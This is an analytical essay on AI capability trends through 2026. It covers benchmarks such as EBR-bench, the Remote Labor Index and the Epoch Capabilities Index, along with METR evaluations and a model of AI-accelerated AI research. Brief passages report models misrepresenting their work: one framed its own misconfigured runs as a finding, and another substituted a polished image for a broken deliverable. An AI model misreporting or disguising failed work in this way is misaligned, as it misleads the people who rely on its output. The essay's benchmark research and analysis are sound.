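Three months before the Riemann proof, Ord argued in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that even fully automating proof would leave the deepest parts of mathematics untouched. His first example is choosing which questions to ask. He notes that the number of statements that fit on one line of a journal exceeds the number of particles in the observable universe. A line of 80 characters drawn from 50 symbols can be filled in about 10¹³⁶ ways, while the universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ particles. Even if only one string in 10⁴⁰ is meaningful, 10⁹⁶ statements remain. A machine that settled one statement every microsecond would almost never reach an interesting one.

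Adding a program that recognises interesting questions would not be enough either, because there are too many possible questions to inspect. Mathematicians somehow arrive at the good ones without generating the rest. Ord sees little evidence either way about whether AI can do this. No good benchmark measures the skill, so labs have no obvious reward to train on. AI would have to develop it as a by-product of reading mathematics or learning to prove things.

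Ord also argues that a question can contain most of the information in a theorem. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the yes-or-no question behind it accounts for about 199 and the answer for one. This shows that questions matter, but the number of bits is a poor measure of how hard each part is. By the same count, Riemann supplied nearly all the information when he posed his hypothesis in 1859, and a proof would add only one bit, even though mathematicians have been looking for one for 167 years.

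His historical example is more persuasive. Someone could have explained the main ideas of higher-dimensional, curved and fractal geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them, so lack of technical skill cannot have been the obstacle. Inventing a field therefore seems different from proving hard theorems within one, and success at proving theorems is limited evidence of an ability to invent fields.

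People had posed the unit distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems long before AI settled them, so Ord's point still stands. But the line between solving problems and posing them is not quite as clean as he makes it. Anyone who writes a long proof has to choose intermediate statements worth proving, which is a small-scale version of asking good questions. Those choices can be tested by whether they help to finish the proof, whereas a new field may take decades to show its worth.

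### Learning from experience

An employee who does a job badly in the first week usually does it better by the tenth. Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether AI does the same. The test uses the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, in which the player explores a wilderness and tries to complete up to 21 objectives. The game involves little spatial reasoning, and few people write about it, so a model is unlikely to have memorised good play. The model plays repeatedly and can keep notes, and only its last few attempts count.

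The first results supported this case. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three achieved far fewer objectives than an expert human, who achieved 20.

The failures were often basic. A player's deck of cards also serves as health and remaining time, because each injury removes cards and the day ends when the deck is empty. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round and could play around 15 rounds a day. A random player lost 3.5 cards a round and could play about five rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and could play fewer than eight. They also tried few of the available deck types, although most of their attempts were free practice.

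The models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an expert's advice, and a more detailed guide later helped them more. They could therefore make some use of good notes, but they did not write such notes for themselves.

By autumn this had partly changed. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a better measure of learning, which compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. At the time of an outside audit in July, the gain from practice was about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models two or three. Models now score higher on average than the median human, and a few runs have matched the best people.

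GPT-6 Astra's first results were even higher because it exploited one powerful card to avoid much of the game's difficulty, as the best human player had done. Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning and thought a single trick would distort the score. The ban is reasonable, although finding a trick that earlier models had missed is also a kind of discovery.

The claim that language models cannot learn from experience at all has therefore failed, but the narrower claim that their learning is limited survives. The model itself does not change during the test, so everything it learns about the game has to fit in its notes and working context. Practice beyond ten games helped so little that Epoch AI stopped running 18-game trials. The auditors, Generality Labs, thought the set-up held the models back, and Epoch AI accepts that better software around them might raise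 the scores. Nobody has yet shown a model improving for months at an unfamiliar job, as a person can.

### Work without an automatic check

RL works best where a program can grade the result, so skeptics expect poor progress elsewhere. The Remote Labor Index tests this on 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in the lead. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%.

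That is rapid progress on work without a simple check, though five projects in six still fell short. One failure shows why checking is hard. For an architectural project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to build an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but concludes that human judges were necessary. Training a model on the verdicts of a judge that missed such substitutions would teach the model to make them.

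In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand his job to AI, and the AI failed every task. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, he put the chance that AI could write a publishable article from supplied data at 5% by the end of 2026 and 50% by around the end of 2028.

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded each result against a list of requirements they would expect a colleague to meet. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, but none of their work was good enough to accept without revision (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

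The models did better on clearly defined work than on anything that needed judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a crowded graphic even though it was given many examples of Epoch AI's style. In a research task, Astra set a token limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but would ideally become suspicious on seeing so many missing answers.

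The November round included newer models, and again none reached the standard expected of an employee on any task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious problem for any lab that relied on models to choose their successors' training data.

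A score of 82% can be closer to full automation than it looks, or further away. Errors add up across a task's requirements, as they do over the steps of a long job. If a task has ten independent requirements, a model that meets each one 65% of the time meets all ten about 1% of the time. That rises to 14% if it meets each one 82% of the time, and to 60% at 95%, so usefulness could rise suddenly. But the last requirements may also be the hardest, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models have been earning their points on the easier ones. So far, Epoch AI has dropped one task from the test, basic chart-making, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

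Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says the model is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He still finds areas where it falls well behind people, but says these gaps are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe. His account suggests broader competence than the scattered points Ruthenis saw in early 2025.

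### Scoring the bear case

Ruthenis's main predictions have fared as follows.

| Prediction of March 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Successors up to GPT-6 bring only subtle gains and meaningless benchmark jumps | Wrong |
| AI beats FrontierMath by the end of 2025, though perhaps not for years | About nine months late |
| Very long reasoning will probably not solve mathematics | Wrong for proof; untested for choosing questions |
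| Reports of AI making discoveries will prove misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| RL will not generalise meaningfully beyond easily checked tasks | Too pessimistic, though a large gap remains |
| Current methods will not lead to AGI or autonomous engineers of exceptional productivity | Open |

The best models still solved less than half of FrontierMath's problems at the end of 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier. Although Ruthenis is skeptical about AI progress, he had thought the test easier than its reputation and expected high scores sooner than they came.

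The first prediction is hard to judge because Ruthenis pictured GPT-5 and GPT-6 as ever larger pre-training runs, and OpenAI built GPT-5 differently. The broader claim that scale alone will not produce AGI is also hard to judge, because labs change their algorithms, data and software along with the amount of compute. *A Bear Case* rules out all the methods known at the time, not only scaling, so its failed predictions are more informative.

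AI's results in mathematics also go well beyond what Ruthenis expected. Proof is only part of the subject, so whether AI has "solved" it is debatable, but Ruthenis conceded in the original essay that such an outcome could undermine everything else in it. Because the failure in mathematics that Ruthenis predicted in 2025 did not happen, anyone who still holds the position needs new reasons to think that the remaining gaps will last.

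The claim that models have unreliable judgment has the best evidence, since Epoch AI found the problem in both rounds of its staff test. A model would refute it by meeting the employee standard on all those tasks and then on new ones from several other workplaces. A model would refute the claim about learning if it started out weak at an unfamiliar job and kept improving through months of practice until it matched an experienced person, without its makers retraining it for that job.

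The claim about questions is the hardest to test quickly. Mathematicians could compare research questions from models and experts without knowing which were which, but their first impressions might be wrong. It would be a stronger refutation if a model opened a field without human direction and mathematicians then chose to work in it. Hassabis's general relativity test would give a faster answer in physics, as long as no knowledge from after 1911 leaked into the training data.

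## Whether o1's successors rose above the trend

Results in one subject cannot show whether a model was ahead of its time in general, even in mathematics, where AI's results surprised nearly everyone. Testing for a break in the trend requires a scale that covers models from different years and a trend line that predicts where a new model should score. On Epoch AI's scale, o1 scored well above the trend line for earlier models. Later reasoning models improved more than twice as fast as non-reasoning models had, but none has stood out from this new trend the way o1 did from the old one.

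### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test makes a poor scale, because strong models soon reach its maximum score and weak ones all score near zero. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines dozens of tests to get around this. The method comes from the design of school exams. It gives each model one number, its capability C. It gives each test two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α, which describes how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. Then

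expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit models' actual scores. Models do not all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap between the sets of tests they take.

Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88%, and one at 170 should score 98%. Models above 170 should all score close to 100%, so the test is of little use for comparing them. But on a harder test, with a difficulty of 170, the models at 160 and 170 should score 12% and 50%, so the index can keep rising after older tests become too easy.

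The scale's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between them. Because the scale has no true zero, a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130.

### One step, then a straight line

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to non-reasoning models and another to reasoning models, using only models that set a record within their group when they came out. The non-reasoning line covers ten models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and rises by 6 points a year. The reasoning line covers 13 models, from o1-mini (a smaller model that OpenAI released alongside o1-preview) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and rises by 14 points a year.

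The reasoning line starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, the day o1-preview came out. That is 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, which is at 132.6 on that date. At the old rate of 6.4 points a year, non-reasoning models would have needed about nine months to gain that much.

The scores available on launch day weren't high enough to be confident that o1 had broken the trend. o1-mini scored 136.6 and o1-preview 135.8, both below 137.7, the top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next non-reasoning model. The break became clear in December, when the full o1 scored 142.7. That was well above the range and 8.4 points above the old trend, which put o1 about 16 months ahead of it.

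No later record-setter did the same to the new line.

| Model | Released | ECI | Reasoning line on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | +1.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | +1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |

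o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the furthest above the line, and GPT-5 Pro is the furthest below. All 13 models lie within about two months' progress of it. Some of this closeness is built in, because Epoch AI fitted the line to these same models. But no straight line could have passed so near all of them if one had leapt far ahead of the rest.

Models released after the trend line was fitted are a fairer test. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The trend line reaches about 165.5 when extended to early September 2026. Small differences mean little because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results arrive. Mantell and Stewart reported that by late October, Fable 5.1 had a score of 166, the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

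Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra rose to the top of the index in November, according to Hong. The trend line reaches about 168 in mid-November, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174. A model would have to be about five months ahead of the line to score above this range, so the test can miss a modest jump.

A separate index shows a sizeable gain that month. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Fable 5.2, though its scale differs from the ECI's. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

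### What reasoning training was worth

Nine or 16 months of progress can also be expressed as compute. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1 on three tests in mathematics and science. For each test, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the compute and scores of OpenAI's ordinary models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute.

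On GPQA Diamond, reasoning training improved scores about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would have. Across all the tests, and across reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimates ranged from no gain to the equivalent of a hundredfold increase, with a central value of about tenfold. The step between GPT generations is a hundredfold increase, or two tenfold ones, so reasoning training was worth roughly half a generation on the tests that suited it. o1 itself probably took less than 20% more compute to train than GPT-4o.

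Training accounts for only part of this gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without long thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the effect of reasoning training from the effect of longer answers, assuming that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The two effects were about equal. A tenfold gain would then be roughly a threefold gain from training multiplied by a threefold gain from longer answers.

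Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the tests in Epoch AI's collection. They did little better than ordinary models at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Tasks like these are hard to grade automatically or depend on skill with images, which probably explains part of the pattern. But several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5 on a test of creative, open-ended answers, so it is hard to predict which tasks will benefit.

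Epoch AI called its own method "quite suspicious". Epoch AI had few data points, had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and ignored other improvements that labs made over the same period. The figure of ten is good evidence that the gain was large on some tests, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### Whether reasoning training caused the break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a break in the trend of four measures: the ECI, an index of mathematics tests, METR's time horizons (the length of the tasks models can complete), and WeirdML V2 (in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems). For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier data and checked how well they predicted the following months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a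 particular date.

Three measures accelerated. Two straight lines predicted them best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. There was a one-off jump between the lines, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted the measures almost as well, so these data do not rule out that progress is still speeding up.

Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and labs have not focused their RL on such conditions. The benchmark also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a break in the trend could easily go undetected. The three measures that did show acceleration focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. They are good evidence of a trend break in that kind of work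 but only weak evidence of one elsewhere.

However, an earlier Epoch AI analysis of the ECI found that progress sped up from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on about 8 April 2024, five months before o1 was released. The 90% range for that date, March 2023 to August 2024, also ends before o1's release.

This is weaker evidence against o1's role than it looks, because the method required the two lines to meet, which ruled out a sudden step. If the data contain a step, such lines can only approximate it by starting the climb early. The two lines from September 2026 show how large this effect can be. Extended backwards, the reasoning line crosses the other in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model came out.

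A better reason for doubt is that non-reasoning models also began improving faster. Their best score rose by 2.6 points in 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 8.8 points in under ten months from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the early pace may have been higher. Some of the later gain may also come indirectly from reasoning models, since DeepSeek trained its non-reasoning model V3 partly on the output of an early version of R1. Even so, labs seem to have been improving their models faster for reasons unrelated to long chains of thought.

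Epoch AI warns that heavier use of RL, more inference compute and written reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other. The evidence for a step at o1 is fairly strong, because o1 and ordinary models from the same period were tested on the same benchmarks at about the same time. It is less clear how much of the faster pace since then comes from reasoning training.

### Time horizons

METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents. It has people and models attempt the same software tasks, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's original work, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI's data include these estimates:

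| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | 30 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |

The horizon estimates show no step at o1. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, had a longer estimated horizon than o1-preview, although their uncertainty ranges overlap. But growth did speed up, from a doubling about every eight months between GPT-4 and that Claude model to one about every four months between o1 and Opus 4.5. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised METR's estimates, but most of the new values fell within the old ranges.

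Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the year's progress in August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out. Labs had scaled up RL a great deal, and several had trained models with much more compute than GPT-4, but he found no very large jumps. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. The data were consistent with a single bump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the older pace.

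GPT-5 was a useful test because at least one forecaster had said in advance what would count as a jump. That forecaster predicted that GPT-5 would have a time horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes and considered anything above six hours far above trend. METR's estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes, slightly below the forecast.

Some people replied that labs had scaled up RL with poor training tasks, and that good ones would bring the jump. In an essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt answered that labs had been acquiring better tasks all along, and that these had probably driven much of the progress of late 2024 and 2025. The trend therefore already included such improvements, and labs would need more of them just to stay on it. Since then, spending on RL environments has grown enormously and the ECI has stayed on trend, which supports his argument.

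By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the models' abilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than double the figure for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. This apparent acceleration may not be real, because the 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours easily includes the roughly seven hours that doubling every four months would have produced by then. METR had few tasks of that length, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take.

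### Claude Mythos Preview

The best candidate for a second jump is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the boldest estimate of the leap in its title. The estimate relies on the AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of Epoch AI's index. Anthropic had calculated how much faster its models were improving after a given release. When it set the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, and when it set the break at Opus 4.6, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. At that multiple, two months equal about 8.6 months of progress at the earlier pace.

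That figure is at the top of the plausible range. The essay also reads the two scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. That eight-point gap equals about six months of progress at the old rate, but a pace of 67.4 points a year would have produced a gap of about 11 points in the two months between the models. The steeper slope also depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, which the essay concludes was probably an outlier.

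The leap looks much smaller when compared with other companies' models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside conversion of Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale, which puts Mythos Preview at about 161, though that may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's reasoning trend line was at 159.5 on the day of the announcement, so the model was little more than a month ahead of the trend.

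Much of the leap was Anthropic catching up. In February, its Opus 4.6 had scored 155.0, two points below the trend line and one point below GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released the same day. Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7.

This does not fully settle the matter, because the conversion starts from Anthropic's own data and so is not an independent test. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale. Mythos Preview could have been about average in mathematics but well ahead in coding and long autonomous tasks, which Todd thought mattered more for automating AI research.

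The model seemed most exceptional at hacking, where it came closest to a new kind of ability. Anthropic launched a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software before others had such models. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the skeptics' point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security tests, and OpenAI released it without comparable alarm.

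Todd considered four explanations for the leap:

- It was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model.
- Models had learned general planning skills that carry over to longer and longer tasks.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

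He thought the first two explanations were the most plausible. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. If the second explanation is right, the model brought forward progress that would have come anyway, and Anthropic could not do this every two months.

Releases after Mythos Preview show that its leap did not start a trend anywhere near as steep as 67.4 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was back on the older trend of Anthropic's index, but it was presumably a smaller model, and its training may have finished too early to benefit from whatever caused the leap. A more useful comparison is with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released two months later and which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. At 67.4 points a year, the score should have risen by almost 12 points in that time. On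 Epoch AI's scale, Fable 5 was only about 1.5 points above the estimate for Mythos Preview, and half a point above the trend line.

### What METR found in later models

Before METR tested Mythos Preview, others predicted its time horizon. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) predicted about 16 hours by comparing earlier models' general scores with their time horizons. Todd expected about 40 hours, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested 87. The longest task in METR's set would take a person about 30 hours, so METR could not have distinguished a time horizon of 40 hours from one of 87.

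In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and it solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged the results consistent with "a roughly on-trend capability advancement". However, METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability, so the tests are weak evidence against a jump.

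From then on, METR depended more on what Anthropic told it. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, drew mainly on the company's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a staff member and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR added a few tests of its own. In one, a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun contest, the model tries to find faster ways to train a small language model. In another, it judges conceptual arguments, and in a third, it does open-ended research and writes a report.

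Three weeks later, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks over ten working days. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing Opus 5.5. METR did not try to place the model on a trend line.

The November evaluation contains the strongest hint of another step. METR called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of its Speedrun result and information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It has since assessed the speed of research at Anthropic with much more inside information. The two models came out just over two months apart, and Epoch AI's trend line rises two to three points in that time, so a noticeable improvement was expected anyway. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary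 before METR approved the final text.

### How much weight the scales can bear

All these comparisons assume that equal distances on a scale represent equal gains in ability, which is doubtful for both the ECI and time horizons. In the ECI's formula, a rise from 12% to 27% on a test counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. This follows from the shape of the curve that Epoch AI chose, and a different curve could fit the scores about as well while stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. The same problem affects IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because the scale's designers defined it that way.

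The choice of tests can also affect the measured trend. Test designers aim for problems that current models partly solve, so the tests change along with the models. If new tests covered an ever narrower range of difficulty, a slowdown could look like steady progress. The formula can correct for this only if every test follows the same curve, and real tests follow it only roughly.

These objections don't change the order of models, because a model that does better on most tests will rank higher under any reasonable formula. They also don't remove the step at o1, which comes from comparing models from the same period on the same tests. The claim that progress is 2.3 times as fast as before is less certain, because it compares the lower part of the scale with the upper part. METR's data doesn't fully confirm that claim, because both measures rely heavily on coding and could share a fault in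 how benchmarks track progress.

Time horizons are known to be distorted in this way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By the older estimates, models' horizons were in the easier range in 2023 and most of 2024, and in the harder range in 2025. This suggests that the acceleration after o1 was, if anything, larger than the raw horizons show.

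Estimates of the growth rate are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 12 hours might mean anything from five to 28 hours. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong as well. This possible bias remains untested.

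A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 on a version of the ECI made up of mathematics tests, but 164 on a version for software engineering, where Fable 5.1 has 167. Ability in one area can jump while the average rises steadily. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty.

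METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), addresses some of these problems by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that depend on judgment. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

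The models did much worse on tasks that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the proposed tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A sudden improvement in this kind of work would matter a great deal for automating research, but it might barely raise an index built mostly from coding and mathematics. METR's staff also have to grade proposed tests by hand, so such results arrive slowly and in small numbers. Establishing a trend, or a break in one, would therefore take much longer than it did for o1.

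## Whether AI that does AI research could turn steady gains into a sudden rise

Epoch AI's trend line has stayed nearly straight since o1, but people directed the research behind that progress. If models take over the research, better methods could arrive sooner, and the models built with those methods could speed up the next round. Capability could then rise sharply within a year or two, even if it still rose smoothly with compute. Nesov's competent engineer would start such a loop. This loop goes further than Gwern's, in which models only supply training data, because the models also improve the training methods.

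### A model of the feedback loop

Two effects compete in such a loop. Better models do research faster, but each further improvement takes more research than the last, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. A single number, *r*, can describe the balance between them: each doubling of the total research done so far yields *r* doublings of capability. Capability here means how efficient a lab's methods are, so it doubles when the lab can train an equally good model with half the compute. Then

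time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ s

where *s* is how many times faster the lab does research after each doubling. Suppose that models do all the research and that doubling capability doubles the research they do in a month, so *s* is 2. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go as follows.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Months for successive doublings |
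|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research as the one before, but the lab works only twice as fast, so progress slows. When *r* is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research, so progress accelerates. An infinite series of doublings would then take about 41 months, though a real lab would hit some limit long before the end.

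At first, models do only part of the research, which weakens the loop. If agents finish half the work instantly, research goes only twice as fast, because people still need as long as before for the other half. If agents instantly finish 90% of the work, research goes ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times. A steady rise in the automated share can therefore speed up research modestly for years, then enormously as the share nears 100%. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

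### How a shortage of chips weakens the loop

Research also takes computation, because somebody has to test each idea. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model from economics in which labour and compute for experiments matter equally:

research pace = √(labour × experiment compute)

If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the labour makes research only 1.4 times as fast (*s* = 1.4), and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2. For a lab with an *r* of 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time than the last if chips are plentiful, but about 12% longer if the supply is fixed. The fixed supply lowers *r*, counted per doubling of labour, from 1.5 to 0.75, so progress slows instead of accelerating.

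A lab with a fixed supply of chips can run twice as many experiments if better methods halve the compute each one needs. But labs need to run some tests on large models, and those tests take more compute as the models grow. A three-month training run also delays the next generation of models, however quickly agents wrote the code for the run.

OpenAI provides some evidence that chips are scarce. In August, it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra to better-protected research environments for security reasons. Over the following week, its RL work on models of Astra's class used 59% less chip capacity, but work on other models expanded to use about 85% of the freed capacity, evidently because researchers had other experiments waiting.

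### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study so far of AI's effect on AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's records on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. They had scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

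Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the public evidence for this conclusion is the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Since October 2025, the AECI has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

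That range covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that other assumptions about how test difficulty varies give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it about 1.8-fold. METR also thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

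In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and it has good reason to distrust self-reports. In its early 2025 experiment, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. When METR (2026) tried to update that result, so many developers refused to work without AI that it could not get a reliable estimate.

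Still, a twelvefold personal speed-up is compatible with a doubling of overall progress, according to Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Part of the progress comes from growth in training compute, which has not sped up, so for overall progress to double, better methods must arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In her square-root model, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, which is 4 to 9 times for the range of 2 to 3 that she uses. She raises her rough estimate to 10 because ideas have also become harder to find after months of faster progress.

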